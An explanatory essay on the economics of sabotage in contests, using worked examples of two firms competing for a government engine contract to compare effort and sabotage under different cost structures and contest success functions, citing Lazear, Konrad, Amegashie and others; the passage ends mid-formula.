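# When Sabotage Pays Better Than Effort in Contests

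## Contests, prizes and what counts as sabotage

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals try to win a prize by spending money, time or other resources they cannot recover. Promotions, lawsuits and patent races are contests in this sense. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* includes military conflicts, elections and sports among its examples.

A contestant can improve its chances by performing better or by making a rival perform worse. Economists call the first effort and the second sabotage, provided it is deliberate and uses up the contestant's own resources. Effort often leaves something useful behind, such as a better product or a faster drug trial. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) points out that sabotage wastes the resources that go into it and also destroys some of what the rival made. Contestants still choose sabotage when they gain more from it than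 from effort.

### Two firms and one contract

Suppose firms A and B compete to supply a government with a new engine. The winner will earn £120 million, and the loser will fall back on smaller jobs worth £20 million. The prize, written V, is the value of winning over losing, so here V is £100 million. (In labour tournaments, where workers compete for promotion, economists call this gap the prize spread.)

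Each firm's output, y, is the performance on which the government compares the two, after effort and sabotage have had their effects. Here that is the engine's test score. A contest success function turns the two outputs into chances of winning. One simple version gives each firm a chance equal to its share of total output:

$$p_A = \frac{y_A}{y_A + y_B}$$

If A scores 30 and B scores 20, A has a 60% chance of winning. The better engine does not always win, because tests are noisy and judges have personal preferences.

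In the contest without sabotage, £1 million buys one unit of effort, which adds one unit of output. If both firms spend £25 million, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50 − 25 = £25 million. If A alone changes its spending, its expected payoff falls to about £24.4 million at £20 million of spending and about £24.5 million at £30 million. So A stays at £25 million, and by the same arithmetic so does B. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing only its own. It need not be good for the contestants. Both firms would be richer if they each spent £5 million, but then either one could gain by spending more.

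Now let the firms sabotage each other. A's expected payoff, on top of what it would earn by losing, is its chance of winning times the prize, minus the costs of effort and sabotage:

$$\pi_A = p_A V - c_e e_A - c_s s_A$$

Here $e_A$ and $s_A$ are A's chosen amounts of effort and sabotage, and $c_e$ and $c_s$ are their unit costs. A's effort and sabotage raise $p_A$, and B's lower it. Besides the cost of the act itself, Chowdhury and Gürtler count the cost of hiding sabotage and the punishment if it is detected. A 10% risk of a £30 million fine adds £3 million to the expected cost. Their payoff function is more general than this one because it uses a single cost function for both activities, so doing a lot of one can make the other more expensive.

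Early contest models left out sabotage, $s$. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit two economists with adding it. Dye (1984), in *The Trouble with Tournaments*, criticised schemes that pay workers for outperforming their peers. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, then supplied the model that most later work follows. Lazear wanted to explain why managers often defend narrow pay gaps as good for harmony, although the best workers may resent them. He argued that when rewards depend on relative performance, a narrower gap gives workers less reason to undermine one another. In the notation above, the employer reduces $V$, accepting a weaker motive for effort in return for less sabotage.

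Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, applied the idea to lobbying and found that sabotage is a feature of contests with few contestants. Harming one lobbyist helps all of that lobbyist's rivals, so when there are many, the saboteur bears the whole cost but shares the benefit. With only two firms, A gets the whole benefit. The two-firm example therefore favours sabotage, and its results may not hold for ten firms.

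### Three ways to set a rival back

*Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) describes three ways economists have modelled the damage: sabotage can cut a rival's output, raise the rival's cost of producing it, or lower the value the rival places on the prize.

Real cases of each are easy to find. In the 1890s John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen to follow his competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. That cut the competitors' output, if output means sales. Amegashie repeats a magazine editor's story about a friend who won promotion after breaking into the office messaging system and altering colleagues' appointment calendars. The colleagues could still do their work, but it took more effort. A company facing a hostile takeover sometimes sells the assets the bidder wanted, which makes the prize worth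 less to the bidder.

Suppose firm A in the engine contest openly sabotages its rival before both firms choose their effort. The table gives the resulting Nash equilibria, with money in millions of pounds.

| What A does to B | B's effort | B's output | A's chance of winning | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| Destroys a fifth of whatever B produces | 24.7 | 19.8 | 55.6% | 19.8 |
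| Raises B's unit cost of effort from 1 to 1.25 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 55.6% | 19.8 |
| Lowers B's prize from 100 to 80 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 55.6% | 15.8 |

Each of the three attacks has the same effect on A. It spends £24.7 million on effort and expects a profit of £30.9 million before paying for the sabotage, compared with £25 million without sabotage. A therefore gains from any of these attacks that costs it less than about £5.9 million.

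The match between the rows is no coincidence. If A destroys a fifth of B's output, B has to buy 1.25 units of effort for every unit that survives, which is the same burden as a unit cost of 1.25. The link between cost and valuation takes one line of algebra. With unit cost $c$, B's payoff is

$$p_B V - c\,e_B = c\left(p_B\,\frac{V}{c} - e_B\right)$$

The bracket is the payoff of a firm with a unit cost of 1 and a prize of V/c. Multiplying a payoff by a constant does not change which choice is best, so B behaves exactly as if its prize had fallen from 100 to 80. Amegashie and Runkel (2005), in *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, use the same step in the other direction, to show that a subsidy to a contestant's costs works like a larger prize. (Amegashie's overview has a slip here: it equates a higher cost with an increase in the rival's valuation, where the algebra gives a decrease.)

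So a theorist can often pick whichever channel makes the mathematics easiest. But the equivalence covers what B does and not how well B fares, as the last column of the table shows. It also requires the damage to be proportional, so an attack that removes a fixed ten points from B's score, however much B spends, has a different solution.

### Hard cases

On 25 February 1964, Cassius Clay, later Muhammad Ali, fought Sonny Liston for the world heavyweight boxing title (Smithsonian Magazine, *When Cassius Clay Signed His Gloves With a Prediction*). After the fourth round, Clay returned to his corner with his eyes burning. In *The Night Cassius Clay Beat Sonny Liston*, Roberts and Smith report that Jack McKinney, a sportswriter who sat near Liston's corner, claimed Liston had told his cut man to "juice the gloves" with an irritant. Other writers thought Clay's own glove had picked up the caustic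 solution from Liston's cut eye, and that Clay had then wiped it onto his forehead. Roberts and Smith doubt this because only Liston's hand crossed Clay's eyes in that round. The referee checked the gloves and found nothing, according to Boxing News. Clay fought the fifth round half blind and took sixteen body blows in a row during one clinch, but he recovered and won when Liston failed to come out for the seventh.

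Chowdhury and Gürtler, who misdate the fight to 1962, use it as an example of both cheating and sabotage. If McKinney was right, it was both, because using the substance broke the rules and lowered an opponent's performance. If the solution on Liston's cut got into Clay's eyes by accident, it lowered his performance just as much but wasn't sabotage, because sabotage has to be deliberate.

Cheating and sabotage also occur separately. An athlete who takes banned drugs cheats by raising his own output. The soup maker Progresso legally sabotaged its rival Campbell's by advertising that Campbell's sold 95 soups containing monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, and Campbell's soup sales in the United States fell by 4 to 5%. Sabotage does not always harm the public. A candidate who exposes an opponent's lies meets the definition of sabotage by lowering the opponent's chances on purpose and at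 some cost, but also leaves voters better informed.

Sabotage, punishment and spite differ in motive. A saboteur wants to win the prize. Someone who punishes is typically enforcing a norm or a sense of fairness and often expects no material gain. Someone who acts from spite will accept a loss to hurt another person, even with nothing to win. These motives are harder to tell apart in politics, where whoever holds power can write the norm. Burma's military rulers were holding Aung San Suu Kyi under house arrest when her party won 59% of the vote in 1990, and they could describe her detention as punishment. Chowdhury and Gürtler reasonably class it as sabotage, because it kept the junta's strongest rival out of the contest.

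It is less clear whether refusing to help counts as sabotage. When Microsoft ranked employees against one another in reviews, some kept information from colleagues to stop them getting ahead. Chowdhury and Gürtler count this as sabotage, and more broadly treat sabotage as the opposite of help. They therefore cite a 1998 survey by Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey, in which Australian employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance, as evidence that sabotage matters in practice. That inference is a bit generous. Staying silent usually takes no effort and leaves a colleague no worse off than if the two had never met, whereas sabotage takes effort and pushes the colleague's output below that level. Hiding information that the job requires an employee to share is sabotage, but an employee who merely stops doing favours has only withdrawn help, and we can't tell from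 the survey which of these happened.

Helping one contestant can be a way of sabotaging another. Amegashie and Runkel mention Republican donors who, in the 2004 American presidential election, gave money both to George W. Bush and to Ralph Nader, an independent candidate likely to draw votes from the Democrat, John Kerry. The donors raised Nader's output in order to lower Kerry's.

Spying is also near the boundary between effort and sabotage. If A steals B's engine design and copies it, A's own output rises and B's engine is as good as before, so the theft, though criminal, works like effort. It becomes sabotage if A uses the stolen design to discredit B's engine. The Watergate burglars broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in 1972 to get information to use against the party, so their spying counts as sabotage.

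### What "sabotage dominates" can mean

Writers who say sabotage dominates effort may mean any of three things, and each can be true while the others are false.

One claim is about shares: sabotage takes more than half of what a contestant spends. Not every model can settle whether this holds. In the appendix to his overview, Amegashie works through a contest in which each contestant's output is its own effort, minus the rival's sabotage, plus luck, and the higher output wins. The gap between the two outputs is then

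$$y_A - y_B = (e_A + s_A) - (e_B + s_B) + \text{luck}$$

A unit of effort and a unit of sabotage change this gap by the same amount, and Amegashie assumes that they cost the same. Equilibrium therefore determines the total, $e + s$, but not how it is split. If the total is 20, the firms might put all of it into effort and produce an average output of 20 each, or divide it evenly and produce an average of zero. Each firm has the same chance of winning and the same costs in both cases, so the split matters only to the customer. A model can determine sabotage's share of the total only if sabotage and effort differ in their costs or effects.

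*Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012) models a contest in which players choose sabotage first and effort second. Players engage in no sabotage until the prize passes a threshold. Above it, effort stays constant and all additional spending goes into sabotage. Sabotage can still be a small part of the total. If effort stops at 25 and a somewhat larger prize leads to 3 of sabotage, sabotage accounts for all the extra spending but only about 11% of the total. The result depends on the model. In Lazear's framework, effort and sabotage both rise with the prize. In Kong-Pin Chen's 2003 model of promotion tournaments, effort rises while sabotage stays constant, which Amegashie attributes to a linearity assumption.

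The strictest claim is that sabotage is a dominant strategy, which in game theory means it is best whatever the other players do. Amegashie and Runkel use the term this way in a four-player knockout contest, but mostly to describe abstaining from sabotage. The weakest player expects the same payoff from the final whoever she meets in it, so she never gains by influencing the other semi-final. In the engine contest sabotage cannot be dominant in this sense, because its value depends on how much output the rival has to lose. If B produces nothing, A wins with any output at all, and money spent on harming B is wasted.

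From here on, sabotage "dominates" when it makes up more than half of a contestant's spending in equilibrium. Sabotage "pays better" than effort when spending one more pound on harming the rival would raise the contestant's chance of winning by more than spending that pound on effort.

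## Comparing what harm and effort buy per unit of cost

Suppose firm A has one more pound to spend. Write $\partial p_A/\partial e_A$ for the rise in its chance of winning from one more unit of effort, and $\partial p_A/\partial s_A$ for the rise from one more unit of sabotage. Dividing each by its unit cost gives what a pound buys, so sabotage pays better than effort when

$$\frac{\partial p_A/\partial s_A}{c_s} > \frac{\partial p_A/\partial e_A}{c_e}$$

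The prize V does not appear in this condition because a larger prize raises the value of an extra percentage point of winning chance equally, whether the point comes from effort or sabotage. V does affect how much of each A chooses. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, A keeps adding sabotage until the gain from the last unit, $V\,\partial p_A/\partial s_A$, has fallen to the cost of that unit. If even the first unit costs more than it brings in, A does none. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, allows for that case and notes that most of the literature assumes an equilibrium in which every contestant chooses a positive amount of every activity.

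### An additive contest

The simplest way to fill in the condition is to let effort add points and sabotage subtract them:

$$y_A = a\,e_A - b\,s_B + \text{luck}$$

Here a is the number of points a unit of effort adds, and b is the number a unit of sabotage removes. The higher output wins, so only A's lead over B matters, and a point of lead is worth the same whether A gains it or B loses it. If one extra point of lead raises A's chance of winning by g, a unit of effort raises it by ag and a unit of sabotage by bg. The g cancels, and sabotage pays better when

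$$\frac{b}{c_s} > \frac{a}{c_e}$$

Suppose A can add one point to its own engine with £1 million of effort, or remove one point from B's by bribing a technician at B's test bench for £0.5 million. With £20 million, A can improve its lead by 20 points through effort alone, 30 points by splitting the money evenly, or 40 points through sabotage alone. As long as unit costs stay constant, A does best by spending everything on the cheaper option. A small change in those costs can therefore reverse A's whole plan. If each point of sabotage also carries a 2% risk of a £30 million fine, its expected cost rises from £0.5 million to £1.1 million, and A puts all its money back into effort.

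Real firms rarely flip like this, because the easy gains run out. The best engineers sign up first, and the most careless technician takes the first bribe. Economists often capture this with quadratic costs, $c_e e^2/2$ for effort and $c_s s^2/2$ for sabotage. The next unit of effort then costs $c_e e$, which climbs as A does more, so $c_e$ and $c_s$ now measure how steeply costs rise. A buys each activity until the next unit costs as much as it is worth:

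$$c_e e = a g V \qquad\qquad c_s s = b g V$$

Solving for e and s, and putting the answers back into the cost formulas, gives

$$\frac{\text{sabotage spending}}{\text{effort spending}} = \frac{b^2 c_e}{a^2 c_s}$$

Effectiveness is squared, but cost is not. If each unit of sabotage becomes twice as destructive, A doubles its sabotage, which quadruples its spending because the cost curve is quadratic. If $c_s$ halves instead, A also doubles its sabotage, but any given amount now costs half as much, so its spending only doubles.

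The table gives a numerical example for two identical firms. The prize is £100 million, a and b are both 1, $c_e$ is 0.05, and each point of lead adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, up to a lead of 50 points. Amounts of money are in millions of pounds.

| $c_s$ | Effort | Sabotage | Effort spending | Sabotage spending | Average output | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
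| Sabotage impossible | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 35 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 30 |
| 0.025 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 | −20 | 50% | 20 |

Each firm's sabotage cancels the other's, so the odds stay even, but both firms still pay for the damage. At a $c_s$ of 0.1, each would be £5 million richer if neither sabotaged, but neither has a reason to stop alone. If B doesn't sabotage, A can raise its payoff from £40 million to £45 million by sabotaging. If B does, A gets £35 million by sabotaging too and £30 million by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by harming the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had done so.

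In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004) designed a three-player laboratory contest with the same feature. In equilibrium, every player sabotages both rivals as much as the rules allow, and three equally able players still each have a one-in-three chance of winning.

### Output cannot fall below zero

The last row of the table has an average output of −20, which is impossible for an engine's test score. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, also got negative output when they solved Lazear's model with quadratic costs. Their "hawks" are workers for whom sabotage costs less than effort, and any contest between two hawks has negative output. When a hawk competes against a "dove", for whom the two costs are swapped, average output is exactly zero for both. If the preferred activity costs half as much as the other, the dove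 produces twice as much as the hawk and destroys half as much, and each wins half the time.

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi do not regard negative output as a serious problem, because it results from a very simple production function. For the question of when sabotage dominates, it is a serious problem. Average output in the quadratic contest is

$$gV\left(\frac{a^2}{c_e} - \frac{b^2}{c_s}\right)$$

and this is negative exactly when $b^2c_e$ is greater than $a^2c_s$, which is also exactly when sabotage takes more than half of spending. Two equal firms that start from nothing can't reach that point without destroying more than they have made.

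If output cannot fall below zero, the firms' behaviour changes even earlier. Assume that luck enters only when the judges compare the engines. At a $c_s$ of 0.1, a firm that gave up effort would save £10 million. Its output would drop from 10 to zero, lowering its chance of winning the £100 million prize by ten percentage points. That loss is also worth £10 million, so the firm is only just willing to continue. If sabotage gets any cheaper, the firm does better to build nothing. Its rival then has nothing to attack and stops sabotaging, which makes building worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the firms have to vary theirs unpredictably. In this contest, firms that start with no output and make fixed choices can therefore devote at most a third of their spending to sabotage.

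Sabotage can do great damage even when it makes up a small share of spending. At a $c_s$ of 0.025, A can destroy the 20 points that B made for £10 million by spending only £5 million. The cheaper sabotage is, the less a saboteur has to spend to destroy all of a rival's output.

Sabotage can take the larger share of spending if rivals enter the contest with existing work that can be destroyed. Suppose each firm already owns a prototype that scores 50. With the choices in the last row, average output is then 30, the floor no longer affects the result, and two-thirds of all spending goes into sabotage. Past work makes a firm a better target because an attacker can destroy in one contest what the firm built over several.

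Another way to keep the rival's output from falling below zero is to let sabotage destroy a share of it. In *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Liu, Lu and colleagues analyse a two-player contest of this kind by turning it into an ordinary contest with a more complicated cost function. They prove that it has exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

### Drawing on the same hours

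Effort is 20 in every row of the table above, so sabotage destroys output without making anyone work less. One reason is that the two activities have separate costs, as if A's engineers and saboteurs never competed for the same hours or money. The other is that sabotage removes a fixed number of points regardless of A's effort. However much B sabotages, A's next unit of effort adds as much to its score as before, so the prospect of sabotage doesn't discourage A from working unless the floor applies.

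A lone employee who spends the morning undermining a colleague has less of the day left for work. Amegashie's appendix model represents this with a single cost function, C(e + s), which gets steeper as the total rises. With a and b both equal to 1, the condition for the best amount of effort is

$$gV = C'(e+s)$$

where $C'$ is the cost of one more unit of either activity. The condition for the best amount of sabotage is the same equation, which is why the model leaves the split open. If sabotage is impossible, the condition becomes $gV = C'(e^*)$, where $e^*$ is effort in a clean contest. Comparing the two gives

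$$e^* = e + s$$

Sabotage displaces effort one for one, so average output, e − s, is $e^* - 2s$. If each firm adds a unit of sabotage, each firm's output falls by two units, because it produces one less and its rival destroys one more. If each firm's effort and sabotage total 20, five units of sabotage each are enough to halve output from 20 to 10, compared with ten units each when the costs are separate.

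Amegashie's overview reports a consensus that sabotage crowds out productive effort. This argument for that view depends on the shared cost function. It fits an office worker with fixed hours or a small firm that has reached its borrowing limit. It fits less well when a rich company pays outsiders to do the damage while its engineers keep working as before.

The split is open only when a and b are exactly equal, because under a shared cost function a unit of sabotage always costs the same as a unit of effort. If b is even slightly larger than a, all 20 units go into sabotage, and if it is slightly smaller, none do.

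### How the size of the prize matters

With separate quadratic costs, effort e and sabotage s are both proportional to the prize V. Halving the prize therefore halves both and leaves sabotage's share of the total cost unchanged. This makes it less obvious why Lazear found it efficient to narrow pay gaps somewhat, since the employer loses effort in the same proportion as it reduces sabotage.

The table can be read in thousands of pounds, as a contest between two managers for a promotion worth £100,000. Their employer keeps what both of them produce and values each point of output at £1,000. Without sabotage, each manager produces £20,000 of value at a personal cost of £10,000, which leaves a surplus of £10,000, the most that any prize can achieve. At a $c_s$ of 0.1, the same prize brings in only £10,000 of value from each manager, at a personal cost of £15,000. The managers will want compensation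 for that cost before they take the job, so the employer pays £5,000 more per manager than it gets.

Let ρ be the ratio of sabotage spending to effort spending. The prize that gives the largest surplus, as a fraction of the best prize in a clean contest, is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

In the example ρ is one half, so the employer should cut the promotion's value to a third, about £33,300. Each manager then produces a surplus of about £1,700, which is far below the £10,000 of the clean contest but better than a loss. When ρ reaches 1, the best prize is zero. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, Drago and Turnbull proposed this in 1991, saying that where sabotage is a serious threat, an employer should motivate people in some other way than a tournament.

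An employer does not always need to narrow the gap. When costs are quadratic, the first bit of sabotage costs almost nothing, so there is always some to suppress. But Liu and colleagues find that if sabotage destroys a share of output and is costly or ineffective enough, an employer of two equal workers can still get the best outcome possible in a tournament without sabotage.

So far, a larger prize has increased effort and sabotage in the same proportion. That can change if their cost curves have different shapes. Even the first act of illegal sabotage usually has a cost, because it carries a risk of prosecution. In the example of the engine firms with 50-point prototypes, we can add a flat charge of £0.6 million per unit of sabotage to the rising cost given by a $c_s$ of 0.025. If the prize is £60 million or less, the first unit of sabotage isn't worth its cost, and both firms compete cleanly.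 At £80 million, each firm spends £6.4 million on effort and £5.6 million on sabotage. At £100 million, it spends £10 million on effort and £12.8 million on sabotage. Spending on sabotage grows faster because the flat charge matters less when the prize is bigger, even though each unit of sabotage is no more effective.

Amegashie's two-stage model from 2012 has a sharper threshold. Sabotage raises the rival's unit cost of effort, and the two identical contestants see the damage before they choose how much effort to make. Each one's chance of winning is its share of total output, as in the original engine contest. To see where the threshold comes from, suppose that effort initially costs £1 million a unit and that a firm must pay £25 million for every £1 million it adds to its rival's unit cost.

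The solution runs backwards from the second stage. If the firms enter it with unit costs $c_A$ and $c_B$, A can expect to earn

$$V\left(\frac{c_B}{c_A+c_B}\right)^2$$

from that stage. When both unit costs equal c, each firm chooses V/(4c) units of effort, and adding a little to B's unit cost is worth V/(4c) to A per £1 million added. At the original unit cost of 1, this is V/4, which is more than the £25 million price only if the prize is over £100 million. Above that, both firms keep sabotaging until V/(4c) has come down to 25. But V/(4c) is also the amount of effort, so effort gets stuck at 25. Money in the table is again in millions of pounds.

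| Prize | Unit cost of effort after sabotage | Effort | Effort spending | Sabotage spending | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 200 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 400 | 4 | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 |

If a government raises the prize from £100 million to £400 million, the engine is no better and the firms are no richer. All the extra activity is sabotage, but spending on effort also rises because the same 25 units of effort cost more. As the prize grows, sabotage's share of spending rises towards a half without reaching it, so sabotage does not dominate even in this contest.

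This result depends on several assumptions. One is that the firms choose sabotage before effort. Raising B's costs helps A only if B responds by working less, so this kind of sabotage would be pointless if the firms chose both at the same time. Another is that every step of sabotage costs the same. Effort in equilibrium equals the price of the next step, £25 million here, so if each step cost more than the one before, effort would keep rising with the prize. Even with the same order of moves, a contestant may prefer to help its opponent, as in a model by Matthias Kräkel that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe. Help can make the contest more lopsided, and both sides then put in less effort, which lowers their costs.

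In Kong-Pin Chen's promotion model, as Münster describes it, a larger prize raises effort but not sabotage. Effort and sabotage share one cost function, as in Amegashie's appendix, but each extra unit of sabotage destroys less than the last. Two equal contestants therefore sabotage each other until the next unit would destroy only as much as a unit of effort would add. The prize does not affect where that point lies, so anything they do beyond it is effort.

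Who sets the prize can also matter. In Chung's *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage*, two contestants choose the prize they will receive if they win, and a more ambitious target raises the cost of their own effort. In equilibrium, they never sabotage each other. A large prize is therefore weak evidence of sabotage unless one also knows how costs vary and whether the contestants chose the prize themselves.

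### More than two contestants

Sabotage quickly loses value in the crowded contests that Konrad described, where the victim's other rivals share the benefit. Suppose n equal contestants each produce y and win in proportion to their output. One more unit of A's own output raises its chance of winning by $(n-1)/(n^2y)$, while removing a unit from one rival raises it by only $1/(n^2y)$. Removing a unit is therefore worth 1/(n − 1) as much as adding one, which means the same with two contestants, a quarter as much with five, and a ninth as much with ten. With ten, sabotaging one rival pays better than effort only if removing a unit costs less than a ninth of what adding one costs. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, prove a matching result for three contestants whose outputs are additive. The gain from a unit of effort equals the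 combined gains from sabotaging each of the two rivals, so with equal rivals each attack is worth half as much as effort. Sabotage loses this disadvantage if a single act hits every rival at once, as when firm A corrupts test software that all its rivals use but it does not.

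## How the rule for picking a winner changes the incentive

In the original engine contest, each firm's chance of winning was its share of total output. Other contest success functions turn the same scores into different chances, which changes how much firm A gains from adding a point to its own score or taking one off firm B's.

### Ratios and gaps

In the ratio form, the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two outputs. Beviá and Corchón (2024), in the textbook *Contests*, credit it to the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. For two firms it is

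$$p_A = \frac{y_A^r}{y_A^r + y_B^r}$$

The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in output raises the chance of winning. Setting r = 1 gives simple shares. With scores of 30 and 20, A's chance of winning is as follows.

| Decisiveness (r) | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 51.5% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

At r = 0 the contest is a coin toss. As r grows without limit, the higher output becomes certain to win. Economists call this limiting case an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays but only the highest gets the prize.

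In the difference form, the chance of winning depends on the gap between the outputs, so 30 against 20 is the same as 130 against 120. Under the ratio form with r = 1, A's chance would be 60% in one case and 52% in the other. Jack Hirshleifer's version of the difference form, from 1989, is an S-shaped curve:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(y_A - y_B)}}$$

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and k has the same role as r in the ratio form. In 2000, Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale used a straight line for the chance of winning, cut off at 0% and 100%. The quadratic-cost examples had this shape, with each point of lead adding one percentage point. The additive contests with luck follow a tournament model that Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published in 1981, in which the shape of the curve depends on how luck varies.

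Amegashie notes that luck can also produce the ratio form, if it multiplies output instead of adding to it and has an exponential distribution. The choice between the two forms is therefore partly a judgement about how luck affects output. If a bad run on the test bench takes about ten points off any engine's score, the gap between the engines' scores matters, but if it takes off about a third of the score, the ratio matters.

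In the ratio form, unlike the difference form, taking a point off B helps A as much as adding a point to A only when the firms are level. With scores of 30 and 20 and r = 1, A raises its chance of winning by 0.8 percentage points if it adds a point to its own engine and by 1.2 if it removes one from B's. B, which is behind, gains 1.2 percentage points by building and 0.8 by sabotage, so it does better to build. Each further point that A removes is also worth more than the one before. With A still at 30, cutting B from 2 points to 1 raises A's chance by 3 percentage points, so a firm that has started to destroy its rival's output may have good reason to destroy all of it.

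### When sabotage destroys a share of output

Some sabotage does damage in proportion to what the rival has made. If A slows down B's computers, B loses more when it is running more tests. A simple way to write this is

$$y_A = \frac{e_A^{\alpha}}{(1+s_B)^{\beta}}$$

An extra 1% of effort raises A's output by about α%. The exponent β measures how destructive sabotage is. If β is 1, one unit of sabotage halves the victim's output and four units cut it to a fifth. Because of the 1 in the denominator, a firm that nobody attacks keeps all its output.

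Putting both outputs into the ratio form gives the odds that A wins:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \left(\frac{e_A^{\alpha}(1+s_A)^{\beta}}{e_B^{\alpha}(1+s_B)^{\beta}}\right)^r$$

A's sabotage is now next to A's effort in the top line. Dividing B's output by five has the same effect on A's chances as multiplying A's output by five. The contest is therefore closely related to the one that Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010) solved in *Multi-activity contests*, for firms that can win business both by becoming more efficient and by lobbying. They showed that the multiplicative form follows from a short list of axioms. The crucial one is that if both contestants scale up the same activity by the same percentage, their chances don't change.

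The extra chance of winning from one more unit of each activity is

$$\frac{\partial p_A}{\partial e_A} = \frac{r\alpha\, p_A p_B}{e_A} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p_A}{\partial s_A} = \frac{r\beta\, p_A p_B}{1+s_A}$$

As before, A buys each activity until V times this gain equals the unit cost, which is constant here. Two identical firms each win half the time, so $p_A p_B$ is a quarter, and the equilibrium is

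$$e = \frac{r\alpha V}{4c_e} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{r\beta V}{4c_s} - 1$$

If the formula for s gives a negative number, the firms do not sabotage at all.

In the table, the prize is £100 million, α and β are both 1, a unit of effort costs £1 million and a unit of sabotage costs £5 million. Spending and payoffs are in millions of pounds.

| r | Effort spending | Units of sabotage | Sabotage spending | Output of each firm | Expected payoff |
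|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.75 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 | 46.25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Contestants start to use sabotage when $r\beta V$ exceeds $4c_s$. This happens once r passes 0.2 if the prize is £100 million, or once the prize passes £20 million if r is 1. Below the threshold, even the first unit of sabotage would bring in less than the £5 million it costs. Because r and V only appear multiplied together, making the government's test twice as decisive has exactly the same effect on spending as doubling the prize.

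The output column shows that that government gains nothing from the firms' extra effort. As r increases from 0.2 to 1, each firm's effort rises from 5 units to 25, but the firm loses four-fifths of what it makes to sabotage, so the engines do not improve. A larger prize has the same result, and if β were greater than α, output would fall as the stakes rose.

Beviá and Corchón's chapter *Sabotage* describes this problem as a trade-off between meritocracy and sabotage. A contest that responds strongly to effort rewards merit, but it also rewards contestants for making a rival look worse. In the example, raising r above 0.2 gets the government no more output and only makes the firms waste more money. If the firms are unequal, a more decisive test may still be worth having because it picks the better supplier more often. Apart from sabotage, another reason to stop short of a perfectly accurate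 test is that ranking equally able contestants too accurately reduces output, as Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2018) find in *The Limits of Meritocracy*.

### Why cheap sabotage need not take over the budget

Dividing sabotage spending by effort spending in the formulas above gives

$$\frac{c_s s}{c_e e} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha} - \frac{4c_s}{r\alpha V}$$

As the prize grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the split of spending approaches β to α. Decisiveness affects how quickly the split approaches that ratio, but not the ratio itself. When α and β are equal, sabotage always takes less than half the budget, though its share approaches half as the prize grows.

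Firms spend more on sabotage than on effort when $rV(\beta-\alpha)$ exceeds $4c_s$, which requires β to be greater than α and the stakes to be high enough. If β is 2, r is 0.5 and the other values stay the same, each firm spends £12.5 million on effort and £20 million on sabotage. The sabotage then destroys 96% of what each firm makes.

The unit cost of sabotage has surprisingly little effect on the split. The next table returns to α = β = 1 and r = 1 and changes only that cost. Money is in millions of pounds.

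| Unit cost of sabotage | Units of sabotage | Sabotage spending | Sabotage's share of spending | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 25 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 37.5% | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 44% | 5 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 49% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 24.5 | 49.5% | 0.5 |

When the unit cost of sabotage falls from £5 million to £0.5 million, each firm buys about twelve times as much sabotage but spends only £4.5 million more on it. In the additive contest with quadratic costs, the same tenfold fall would multiply the ratio of sabotage spending to effort spending by ten. So an observer cannot infer from a rival's steady sabotage budget that the damage is also steady.

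The difference comes from diminishing returns. The first unit of sabotage halves B's output, while the 25th removes only 4% of what is left. Easy sabotage is therefore very worthwhile for A at first, but A does so much of it that adding more is no longer especially worthwhile.

### When no fixed plan is safe

These formulas come from looking at small changes, so they don't rule out a gain from a large one. At r = 1, each firm in the main example buys 25 units of effort and 4 of sabotage, and expects £5 million. If A alone cuts back to 20 units of effort and 3 of sabotage, its chance of winning falls to 39% and it expects £4 million. If it goes up to 30 and 5, its chance rises to 59%, but it again expects only £4 million. If it keeps its effort at 25 and gives up sabotage, its chance drops to 17% and it expects to lose £8.3 million. If it quits, it gets nothing. No other combination gives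 A more than £5 million either, so this is an equilibrium.

It only just holds together. In general each firm expects

$$\frac{V}{2} - \frac{r(\alpha+\beta)V}{4} + c_s$$

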